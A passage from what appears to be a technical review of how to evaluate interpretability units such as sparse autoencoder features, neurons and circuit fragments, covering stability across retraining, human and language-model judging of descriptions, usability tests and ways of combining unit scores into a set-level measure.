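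Results on an artificial dataset support the mechanism more directly. Each activation was a sum of eight directions from a list of 100. Of the 100, 80 pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation within the plane, the paper's explanation, can't fully account for so low a rate. If 20 learned features were spread around a plane, each would have a neighbour within 46 degrees in any other run, so the learned features must either bunch together or point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the subspaces as one source of instability and say they have not shown that it accounts for every unstable feature.

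### Three interpretations of instability

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement between runs. They count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both match it to the same feature in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The nearest equivalent in the GPT-2 study is the mean reappearance rate of 0.75, which is also the average share of features with a match in another run. The stricter definition probably explains part of the difference, but the models, layers and dictionary sizes also differ.

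Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses. They attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve.

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary instead of the random start. They inserted features from an SAE with 1,536 features into one with 768 and checked whether reconstruction improved. The 657 features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. One of these features, for the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest neighbours.

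Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of a larger SAE's features, to see whether those features could be broken down further. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time when given descriptions of the feature's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

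A feature's reappearance rate applies only to the SAE design and dictionary size that produced it. Suppose that every SAE with a large dictionary learns a feature for "blue square", while every SAE with a small one learns separate features for "blue" and "square". All three features would have a reappearance rate of 1 among SAEs of their own size, even though the large SAEs represent as one feature what the small ones represent as two.

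Feature stability depends heavily on the SAE's design. In the GPT-2 study, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, compared with 5% to 12% in TopK SAEs, but the L1 SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Dictionary size has no consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary size reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M.

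Public SAEs can also look more stable than they are. The Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in its collection started from the same random seed. Agreement between those SAEs is therefore weak evidence that SAEs trained from different seeds would agree.

### Does stability predict interpretability?

On average, stable features are easier to describe. In the GPT-2 study, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge which of 14 new texts activated the feature. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Perfect scores are more informative than averages here because, as the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 texts activate the feature. Answering "yes" every time would therefore score 0.86, above the 0.82 average for a standard SAE.

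Paulo and Belrose found the same tendency, along with many exceptions. One of their features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it, and a description about characters inside longer words. A specific, easily described feature can therefore be missing from the next run.

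Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this question in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They measured a feature's stability as its average cosine with its partners in two other runs. For each of 35 known biological concepts in each of 21 layers, they took the feature that detected the concept best. Across these 735 cases, stability had a correlation of 0.51 with how well the feature detected its concept (its F1 score).

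Most of this correlation comes from differences between kinds of concept. Features for particular amino acids had an average F1 of 0.84, and 56% of them appeared in all three runs. Features for functional sites had an average F1 of 0.21, and only 15% appeared in all three. Within a single kind of concept, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.19, so stability is a poor guide to which of two functional-site features detects its concept better.

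Jedryszek and Crook also tried stability as a filter, to avoid the cost of having a language model examine every feature. In their test, Claude had to pick out the intruder from five stretches of protein, the other four of which activated the feature. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The alternative filter, *residue precision*, needs no second SAE and is the share of a feature's active residues that are the same amino acid.

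| Features tested | Number | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 141 | 17 |
| Stability of at least 0.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Residue precision of at least 0.5 | 25 | 14 |

Both filters raised the pass rate from 12% to more than 50%, but residue precision kept 14 of the 17 passing features and stability kept only nine. This doesn't show that residue precision is a better measure of interpretability in general, because the test mostly favors features for a single amino acid. A rule that compared only the amino acids in the five stretches did slightly better than Claude. The researchers also thought of residue precision after seeing results on the same features, and have not tried it on new ones.

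The features that the stability filter rejected are a stronger argument against relying on it. They include four features for zinc-binding sites and one for a histidine in a motif found in certain enzymes, all with stabilities between 0.21 and 0.41. The descriptions of the zinc features agreed with annotations in SwissProt, a protein database. The language model that wrote the descriptions had been given some of those annotations, so the check is not fully independent, but excluding the proteins it was shown did not change the result. In proteins that contain the motif, the histidine feature was active only on the motif's own histidine. Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the five features belonged to subspaces that recurred across runs. They grouped each feature with up to seven others that were active at the same time, and found no sign of a shared subspace. The overlap between runs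 averaged 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid features. Five features are too few to settle the matter, but an unstable feature evidently can be informative even when no recurring subspace is found.

A local score should therefore consist of two separate numbers, the reappearance rate and the fit, rather than their product. The product would be almost the same for the zinc features as for a feature that nobody can describe, although these two kinds of feature need opposite treatment.

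### Neurons and circuit fragments

Neurons are part of the network, so everyone who studies the same copy of a model studies the same neurons, with no dictionary to retrain. The results can still depend on the choice of inputs, but this seems to matter less than retraining a dictionary. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons in GPT-2 whose activations best separate sentences about a concept, such as "cat", from other sentences. They repeated the search with eight random draws of sentences. The sets of neurons had an overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.8, so two sets of equal size would share almost nine-tenths of their members.

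A neuron can change its role during training. In three Pythia models, Fedzechkina and colleagues found little overlap between the neurons for a concept at successive checkpoints before step 36,000, and more later. Overlap rose even though the later checkpoints are much further apart, up to 71,000 steps compared with fewer than 500 for one early pair, so the neurons do become more stable. Wilam's concept profiles also kept changing between checkpoints. A neuron's label therefore needs to name the checkpoint, and further training is a reason to measure again.

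The relations between concepts seem to settle before the individual neurons do. By about step 4,000, neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" already overlapped with those for "animal" in a stable pattern, although the neurons for each concept were still changing. As with SAE features, the overall structure can be more reproducible than the individual units.

Circuit fragments have an additional source of variation, because a search has to decide which units belong to them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats this search as a statistical estimate. Each component of the network has some true importance for a behaviour over all relevant inputs. Researchers estimate it from a sample of inputs and of perturbations, such as replacing the component's activation with its value on another input. A selection rule then picks the circuit *C*:

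$$C = \mathcal{A}\left(\{\hat S(e)\},\ \Lambda\right)$$

Here $\hat S(e)$ is the estimated importance of component *e*, $\mathcal{A}$ is the selection rule, and Λ denotes its settings, such as the importance cut-off. The circuit depends on the sample and the settings as well as on the model, but researchers seldom report how much it would vary with a different sample or different settings.

Suppose a circuit search keeps components whose estimated importance is at least 0.10. A component with a true importance of 0.11, estimated with a standard error of about 0.02, will fall below the cut-off in 31% of samples. If a circuit has ten such components with independent errors, all ten will be selected together only about 2% of the time. Repeating the search on resampled inputs would show how often each component is selected, which is the circuit's equivalent of a reappearance rate. If the components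 are SAE or transcoder features, they also depend on the random start of training, which adds further variation.

### When to score the subspace

It makes sense to score a subspace instead of its features when the subspace reappears after retraining but the features don't, and when one description covers the whole subspace. Days of the week are a likely example. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2 features places the days around a circle in a plane. One SAE might have a feature that is strongest on Monday and Tuesday, while the nearest feature in another run is strongest on Wednesday. Neither feature's label would fit the other run, but "days of the week" would describe the plane in both. The length of an activation's projection onto the plane is one number per input, so the plane can be scored as a unit with the usual measures of fit.

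The subspace also has to recur more than chance would predict. A random plane in 768 dimensions contains on average only 0.3% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so finding the same plane twice is strong evidence. GPT-2's unstable features occupy a region of about 500 dimensions, and a random region of that size would contain 65%, so finding it twice is much weaker evidence. A short description is also unlikely to cover everything in a region that large. Features for "Tor" and "wr" at the start of a word may both lie in it without forming a concept that anyone would use. In that case it is better to look for smaller groups, or to keep the features as units and state that their scores apply to only one SAE.

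Another option is to build a dictionary from the features that reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average description score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary one. But this method requires several training runs, and it would leave out features like those for zinc.

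## Judging whether people can use the concept

A feature's description may be useless to readers even if it is accurate, it stays the same on every rerun, and the feature reappears after retraining. "Usable" could mean that people agree on the description, that they can predict the feature's activity from it, or that it helps them do a task with the model. A description can meet one of these standards without meeting the next. Suppose a feature is active only on citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Several readers could all label it "legal citations" after seeing its strongest examples. They would then wrongly predict activity on a citation of a German statute. A corrected label would fix their predictions, but it might not help anyone find out why the model sometimes invents court cases.

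### Agreement on a label

To measure agreement, researchers show several people the same examples and have them judge independently. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their answers were unrelated. Kappa is the rescaling formula again, with chance agreement as the null. If two people each say that 10% of texts fit a label, they will agree on 82% of texts by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

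The best-known early ratings come from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which one of the paper's authors rated features and neurons from a one-layer transformer without knowing which were which. The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the unit's activations and its effect on the next token. The rater saw examples from 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the unit's highest activation, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest examples. Across 412 bands from 162 units, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The difference is large, but with only one rater, the study can't show whether a second person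 would have written the same descriptions.

A more recent study, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), used more people to judge SAE features in transformers that process images. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 items from a random mix of features and neurons and rated each one "yes", "maybe" or "no" for interpretability, again without knowing which kind it was. Since experts might be too generous, they repeated the exercise with 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. The researchers then labelled about 6,600 features from three models, 200 per layer, and refined the labels by checking one another's work.

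The ratings show that people felt able to interpret a unit, but not whether they agreed on what it means. Two people could both answer "yes" when one had "dogs" in mind and the other "lawns". Kim and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each rating, so their method could reveal such cases. The cross-checking probably improved the 6,600 labels, but labels that people have revised together can't show how often they would have agreed independently.

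Ratings also depend on what the raters see, so a low rating can come from a poor display. Kim and colleagues found that features were much easier to interpret when the display included the small image patch that activated them most, not just the whole image. Features in early layers had looked uninterpretable but were consistently clear at the level of patches.

### Predicting a unit's activity

People can agree on a wrong label, so a stronger test is to have them predict how the unit will respond. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a large experiment of this kind with paid online workers. On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, and on the other side, nine that activated it least. Two new images appeared in the middle, one that activated the unit strongly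 and one that did so weakly, and the participant had to pick the strongly activating one.

Each participant completed at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five obvious ones to check attention. The study covered 767 units from nine image networks, with about 30 people per unit. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and discarded about 43% of them, mostly because participants failed the quality checks.

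Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the rescaled score is

$$\frac{p - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p - 1$$

An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8. If people either know the answer or guess, this number is the fraction of trials in which they know it. Someone who knows the answer in 80% of trials and guesses in the rest will get half of the guesses right, for a total of 90%. In the experiment, accuracy was about 80% for every network, which rescales to about 0.6.

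Scores for single units are much less certain than these averages. With 30 responses and an accuracy of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14. Rescaling doubles this margin, so the unit's score is 0.6, plus or minus 0.29. Thirty responses per unit are enough to compare networks with many units each, but not to rank two units with similar scores.

The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new images from the extremes of the unit's activations. When they repeated it for two networks with less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, even with images from the 99th percentile, and units that were easy in the first test were often hard in the second. The weaker images may show a different behaviour from the one in the reference images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that the activations have a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top,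 but a unit could respond to dogs at high activations and to several other things lower down and still have a smooth distribution. In that case, the drop in accuracy shows that the strongest examples don't explain the unit's ordinary behaviour.

The participants never saw a label and could succeed by matching colours or backgrounds, without being able to say what the unit responds to. In the test of SAEExplainer described earlier, by contrast, three annotators had only a written description and used it to choose between two texts. The same formula puts the results of both experiments on one scale.

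| What people were given | Accuracy | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Example images | about 0.80 | 0.60 |
| SAEExplainer's descriptions | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Claude's descriptions | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Neuronpedia's default descriptions | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The first row isn't comparable with the rest because the units and inputs differ. The last three rows cover the same 50 features, so they show how much a person's success depends on the explanation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that it also depends on the explanation with images. Real photographs helped people more than synthetic images designed to activate the unit, in all the networks where they compared the two. A usability score therefore applies to a unit paired with a particular explanation.

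Barez and colleagues subtract people's accuracy without the explanation. This baseline also needs checking, because it may be above 0.5 if, for instance, strongly activating texts tend to be longer. Testing a control group that sees the two options but no explanation would show whether it is.

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, a small network by current standards, would cost about $25,000, or less than $4 per unit.

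### Image similarity as a substitute for people

Because testing people is expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper measures that predict people's accuracy. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that two simple ones, how rarely a unit is active and how concentrated its activation is within an image, did not predict it reliably.

A better substitute does the two-choice task itself. The Machine Interpretability Score, from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s^{++}$ be the average similarity of the strongly activating new image to the strongly activating references, and $s^{+-}$ its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let $s^{-+}$ and $s^{--}$ be the same for the weakly activating new image. The probability of a correct choice is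 then

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s^{++} - s^{+-}) - (s^{-+} - s^{--})\big]\Big)$$

and the score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images. The constant α sets how confident the choices are, and the researchers fitted it on 5% of the units that people had judged. They give its value as 0.16. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a score above 0.58, although the published scores reach 0.99, so they presumably divided by it. Suppose that the strong image has similarities of 0.60 and 0.40 to the two sets of references, and the weak image 0.35 and 0.45. The bracket is 0.30, and dividing by 0.16 gives a *p* of 0.87.

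Across units, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. A perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because 30 responses per unit give a noisy estimate of accuracy. When the score and accuracy were averaged over the units in each network, their correlation across networks was 0.98.

A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers made their predictions before collecting the data. In each of two networks, they used the score to pick the 42 easiest and the 42 hardest units among those nobody had tested. The average predicted accuracy was 0.99 for the easy units and about 0.6 for the hard ones. They then recruited 236 people, whose accuracy was close to the predictions for both groups of units.

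Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with people. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. The researchers hope that others will train networks to score well. This would be risky without new human tests, since training could produce units whose top images are similar according to DreamSim but not to people. Like the human task, the score never uses a label, so it can't show whether anyone could name the concept.

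An earlier substitute did much worse. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an older similarity model to predict which image people would choose. Its predictions reached an AUC of 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet-50, where chance is 0.5. It was less accurate for later layers, and they restricted most of their analysis to an early one. An average over all layers would have hidden this drop in accuracy, so a substitute should be tested on the kind of unit it will score.

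### Language models as judges

For text, a language model usually replaces human judges, at a far lower cost that is still falling. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection scoring with open models cut the cost about 150-fold compared with the original simulation method. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) scored 400 neurons with about 4,400 requests, which produced about 280,000 judgments on single tokens. Each request typically took 1.15 seconds and eight ran at once, so the scoring took about ten minutes.

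*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) makes the most detailed comparison with people. It uses the same kind of intruder test as Jedryszek and Crook, but with texts instead of proteins. For 56 features, the paper correlates a human judge's accuracy with that of five language models. The last column gives each model's correlation with Claude.

| Model | With the human judge | With Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
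|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 1 |

The four larger models agree with one another more than any of them agrees with the human judge. The models may share tendencies that people lack, but noise probably explains part of the difference. The human judge did only 10 to 20 trials per feature, while the models did 100. With 15 trials and an accuracy of 0.6, the standard error is 0.13.

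Agreement also depends on the person. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Testing only the first person would have made Claude look as good as a human judge.

Two small studies in 2026 broadly support using a language model in place of human judges. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes routers, the components that send each token to a few of a model's many sub-networks. Two people and a language model independently marked whether examples fitted a description. The people agreed with the model about as often as with each other. The paper found no significant difference between the two rates of agreement, but with such a small sample the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

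*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) had a language model and human users describe two image features and predict their activations. The model did better overall, although it read captions instead of seeing the images. But on images that didn't activate the feature, 7 of the 16 users beat the model. The paper analyses these images separately as trivial cases, but they matter in practice because an SAE feature is inactive on almost every input. A judge that sees the concept where it is absent will therefore make most of its mistakes on such inputs.

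Scores from machine judges also need a baseline. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains how SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, scores a description. The judge sees 14 short passages, four that activate the feature and ten random ones, and lists those it expects to activate the feature. If the score is the share of passages judged correctly, answering "none" every time would get about 0.71. On a scale where 0.71 counts as zero and a perfect score as 1, a score of 0.80 would become 0.30.

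A judge might also score well without using the description, by exploiting patterns in how researchers select and mark the passages. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* is about this problem. Giving the judge descriptions of other features would detect it, since the score of a judge that relies on the description should then fall to chance.

### Descriptions that a machine understands better

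*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2024) compared machine-written descriptions with human ones for 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Four experts first described some neurons, and the one whose descriptions scored best, a co-author, wrote the human descriptions for the comparison. A language model trained for the task predicted a neuron's activations from each description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

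The machine's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. With a different scorer that had no special training, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so the machine's lead doesn't depend entirely on the trained scorer. But it may depend on the number of attempts, since the machine chose the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron, while the expert tried about three.

The expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, so writing just one description for each of the 458,752 neurons would take about 27,500 hours. Choi and colleagues described them all automatically for about $21,000, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

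But no person had to use either kind of description. A score of 0.61 shows that a language model can predict activations from the text. Choi and colleagues warn that training the scorer could lead it to reward descriptions that people find less interpretable. In one of their examples, the best description of a neuron, with a score of 0.86, lists word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". A reader who doesn't know Cyrillic can't apply this description to Russian text as the scorer can.

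Suppose a language model predicts a unit's activations with 95% accuracy in a two-choice test from the description "histidine in a zinc-binding motif". A biochemist with the same description might reach 90% and a lawyer 55%. The rescaled scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. All three are correct, but the model's score is little evidence of how well the lawyer can use the description. Before relying on a machine scorer, researchers should have the intended readers make predictions from a random sample of the descriptions, on the same inputs. If the machine does much better, its scores measure how accurate the descriptions are, and researchers should measure usability separately. Choi and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to train the scorer on the activations that people would predict from each description.

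### Doing a task with the labels

Accurate predictions may still not help people do anything they want to do. Barez and colleagues propose measuring *debugging utility*, which is how often people fix a model's errors with an explanation minus how often they do so without one. This requires two groups of people, a model with a known fault, and an agreed test of whether they have fixed it. The groups also need to be large. If 20 of 30 participants fix the fault with labels and 15 of 30 fix it without them, the utility is 0.17, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.41. A study of this size would often find no significant benefit even if the labels helped. Detecting a true difference of 0.17 with 80% probability takes about 140 people per group. Studies should therefore report a confidence interval with any null result, to help readers tell whether a large benefit is unlikely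 or there were too few participants to detect one.

If one group of participants gets a tool with labels and the other gets nothing, any benefit could come from the tool's example texts or charts. For a fairer comparison, researchers can give both groups the same tool and remove the labels for one. A third group could receive labels that belong to other units. If this group does as well as the group with the correct labels, the correct labels weren't what helped.

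Published studies are often more open-ended. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each participant joined a two-hour video call, learned to use a tool for browsing SAE features and then had 30 minutes to examine a model that sorts news articles by topic. For each feature, the tool shows how often it is active, how often the model makes mistakes when the feature is active, and the text that activates it most. Participants looked for features linked to mistakes or to particular predictions, such as *Sports*. This shows how people explore a model and where they get stuck. But a feature that is active during mistakes may not cause them, and an open-ended session doesn't give people a specific fault that they either repair or fail to repair. A controlled study with 280 participants would also take 560 hours if it needed equally long sessions.

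Other papers report that people have used labels to find or fix faults. Kim and colleagues used their features to find irrelevant cues that image classifiers rely on, and reduced this reliance with simple manual edits. Choi and colleagues say that users of their interface have traced known failures of Llama 3.1 8B to irrelevant cues that nobody had noticed. Both are evidence that people can act on labels, but a comparison group is needed to show how much of the success is due to the labels.

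The trials by Choi and colleagues also revealed problems that a prediction score can miss. Some neurons with biblical descriptions were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know about such cases, but a test of mostly strongly activating text hardly covers them. Users also faced too many descriptions at once, even when each was easy to read. The interface groups related neurons to help with this, but the groups were sometimes uninformative.

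### Expertise, detail and concepts without words

The base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found show how much a person's ability to use a concept can depend on what they know. Base64 is a way of writing any kind of data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and to most people it looks like random text. An SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, and an SAE with 4,096 had three. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, one responded mainly to digits, and the third followed no obvious rule. The researchers eventually noticed that the third responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and worked out that it detects base64 that encodes ordinary text.

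Someone who had never seen base64 would probably call all three features meaningless. A programmer would recognise them at once but might label all three "base64". Even with the right label for the third, few programmers could apply it by eye, though anyone with a decoder could. Anyone reporting a usability score should therefore state who the readers were and what tools they had.

The right level of detail depends on the purpose. "Base64" is enough for someone who wants to know whether a model has detected encoded data. Explaining why the model predicts a letter next rather than a digit requires knowing which of the three features is active. A two-choice test can measure either level, depending on the wrong option. If the wrong option is ordinary English, the label "base64" will give nearly perfect accuracy for all three features, but if it is base64 that activates one of the other two features,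 the label will do no better than guessing.

Some units respond to things that people can see but can't easily name. Kim and colleagues found that features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of these responded to the narrow space between two objects, or to the vanishing point where parallel lines seem to meet. People may struggle to write a label for such a feature but still do well when they choose between images. Reporting only the labeling result would make the feature seem to respond to unrelated things.

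People can also learn a concept that is new to them. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, extracts concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human players don't already have, checks that they influence its play and teaches them to chess experts, including grandmasters. With this approach, one would measure usability after teaching the concept. One would test people on new positions before and after they study examples of it, and compare their improvement with that of players who spent the same time on other positions, since practice alone can help. The concept doesn't need a descriptive name, as long as people who have studied it can recognise it in positions they haven't seen.

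## Combining unit scores into one number for a set

The checks described so far give at least three numbers per unit: how well the concept fits, how often the same concept returns, and how well people can use it. Fifty units would have 150 such numbers, and anyone comparing two unit sets will want fewer. There is no standard way to combine them. The formula below is an illustration built from these parts, not a published score:

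$$q_u = F_u\,R_u\,H_u \qquad\qquad Q(S)=\sum_{u\in S} w_u\,q_u$$

Here $F_u$ is the fit of unit *u*, rescaled against a null. $R_u$ is its stability, the share of repeated measurements that return the same concept. $H_u$ is its usability, people's rescaled accuracy when they predict the unit's activity from the concept. The weights $w_u$ sum to 1. The table applies the formula to three invented units.

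| Unit | Fit | Stability | Usability | Product | Share of the set's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

The set scores 0.43 with equal weights and 0.24 with the activation shares as weights. The second score is lower because unit C has the worst description and most of the activation. Using the lowest unit score instead would give 0.10.

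### What each rule assumes

Multiplying the components treats each one as necessary. If a label fits no better than chance but returns every time, the product is 0, while the average of the three components would be at least 0.33. Averaging the components within each of units A, B and C, and then averaging across the units, gives 0.72.

A product also shrinks as components are added. Three components of 0.8 give 0.51 and four give 0.41, so products with different numbers of components aren't comparable. The geometric mean, here the cube root of the product, avoids this. Components of 0.8 give 0.8 however many there are, and a single zero still makes the result zero.

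When unit scores are averaged, high scores offset low ones. The average is useful for estimating how well someone would understand a typical member of *S*. The minimum is more useful for a circuit fragment in which A feeds B and B feeds C, because a wrong description of C undermines the explanation of the whole chain. But measurement noise lowers the minimum, and the effect grows with the size of the set. If every unit has a true score of 0.60 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest of three measured scores will average about 0.52, and the lowest of fifty about 0.38.

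The size of a set can affect its average too. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compares neurons with SAE features and notes that a single fact typically activates more neurons than features, sometimes 20 or more. The paper scores units one at a time because averaging over the larger group would bias the neurons' score downwards. Suppose two methods rank the same four units, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If one method keeps the top two and the other keeps all four, their averages are 0.8 and 0.6.

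The illustrative formula can also count instability twice. Suppose the labelling method finds the right concept for unit C in half of its runs, and that the fit is 0.80 when the concept is right and 0 when it is wrong. The average fit over all runs is 0.40, which already includes the failures, so multiplying by a stability of 0.50 penalises them again. If the people in the usability test also receive labels from all the runs, the same failures count a third time. To avoid this, one can either measure fit and usability for a single final label and keep stability as a separate factor, or average over runs and leave stability out. Before usability is included, both approaches give unit C a score of 0.40.

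Fit and usability also overlap, since people can't predict a unit well from an inaccurate description. Stability in this formula refers only to the label, so an SAE feature's reappearance rate is a separate number.

### Weighting units by their share of the activity

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang argue that the most active SAE features deserve extra weight, because a wrong description of one of them distorts a large part of what the SAE represents. They define the *dominance* of feature *i* on input *x* as its share of the total activation,

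$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|z_i(x)|}{\sum_j |z_j(x)|}$$

and average this over inputs. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 and all others are inactive, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 131,000 features, and found that activity was very unevenly distributed. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. If all features contributed equally, ten out of 4,096 would supply 0.24%. The ten features with the largest shares must supply at least as much as the ten most frequently active ones.

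To find out whether dominant features are also well described, Zhang and Wang developed Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), which works as follows.

1. Calculate each feature's average dominance, discard features that are active in fewer than 80 text sequences, and sort the rest into quarters by dominance. Draw 20 features from each quarter.
2. Give a language model the 20 sequences that activate a feature most, and ask for a description of at most 15 words.
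3. Sort the feature's other sequences into groups with high, medium and low activation.
4. Show a language model the description and one sequence from each group, with the most active token highlighted, and have it rank the three by activation. Do this 20 times.
5. Score the feature by the share of rankings that are entirely correct, and average the scores within each quarter. Guessing gets one ranking in six right, or 17%.

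On average, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, or 0.54 and 0.57 when rescaled against guessing. The dominant quarter did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The difference is small but statistically significant across the whole collection, though two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference. It also doesn't clearly extend to larger models. In SAEs for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the dominant quarter did worse in only 42% to 50%, about what one would expect if dominance made no difference. In SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, it did worse in 75%.

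The result also depends on the test. On two SAEs where DAME found gaps of 12 and 9.5 percentage points, a yes-or-no test of the same features found none. Zhang and Wang argue that yes-or-no tests miss errors about how strongly a feature responds. For each of 80 artificial features, they paired a correct description with one that swapped the strong and medium triggers. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. This shows that DAME detects ordering errors, as it was designed to, but not that these errors matter most to a reader.

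Which features appear clearer can depend on the metric. In artificial data with known concepts, dominant features correlated more strongly with their best-matching concept than other features did (0.45 versus 0.27), but their activity was slightly less confined to a single concept.

An alternative is to weight units by how much removing them hurts the model's performance. This can put most of the weight on units that would not reappear after retraining. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

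The cause is a single direction that accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's activations at the layer they studied. Each SAE rebuilds this direction from its own group of partly aligned features, whose remaining components cancel one another. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs on activations without this direction and added it back after training. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features now had a match. In two Gemma 2 models, where the direction is less dominant, 87% and 92% had a match even without this step. A researcher who weights units by importance should therefore check the stability of the units with the largest weights separately, because it may differ greatly from the set's average.

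### Properties that belong to the set

Any average of unit scores leaves out how the units relate to one another. Adding two near-copies of unit A to the invented set raises the equal-weight score from 0.43 to 0.53, although people understand the layer no better. Zhang and Wang propose five criteria for a whole dictionary of features, and only one, monosemanticity, is about single units.

| Criterion | Requirement | Usual measurement |
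|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two units represent the same concept | Cosine similarity between directions |
| Completeness | Every concept in the layer has a unit | Reconstruction error |
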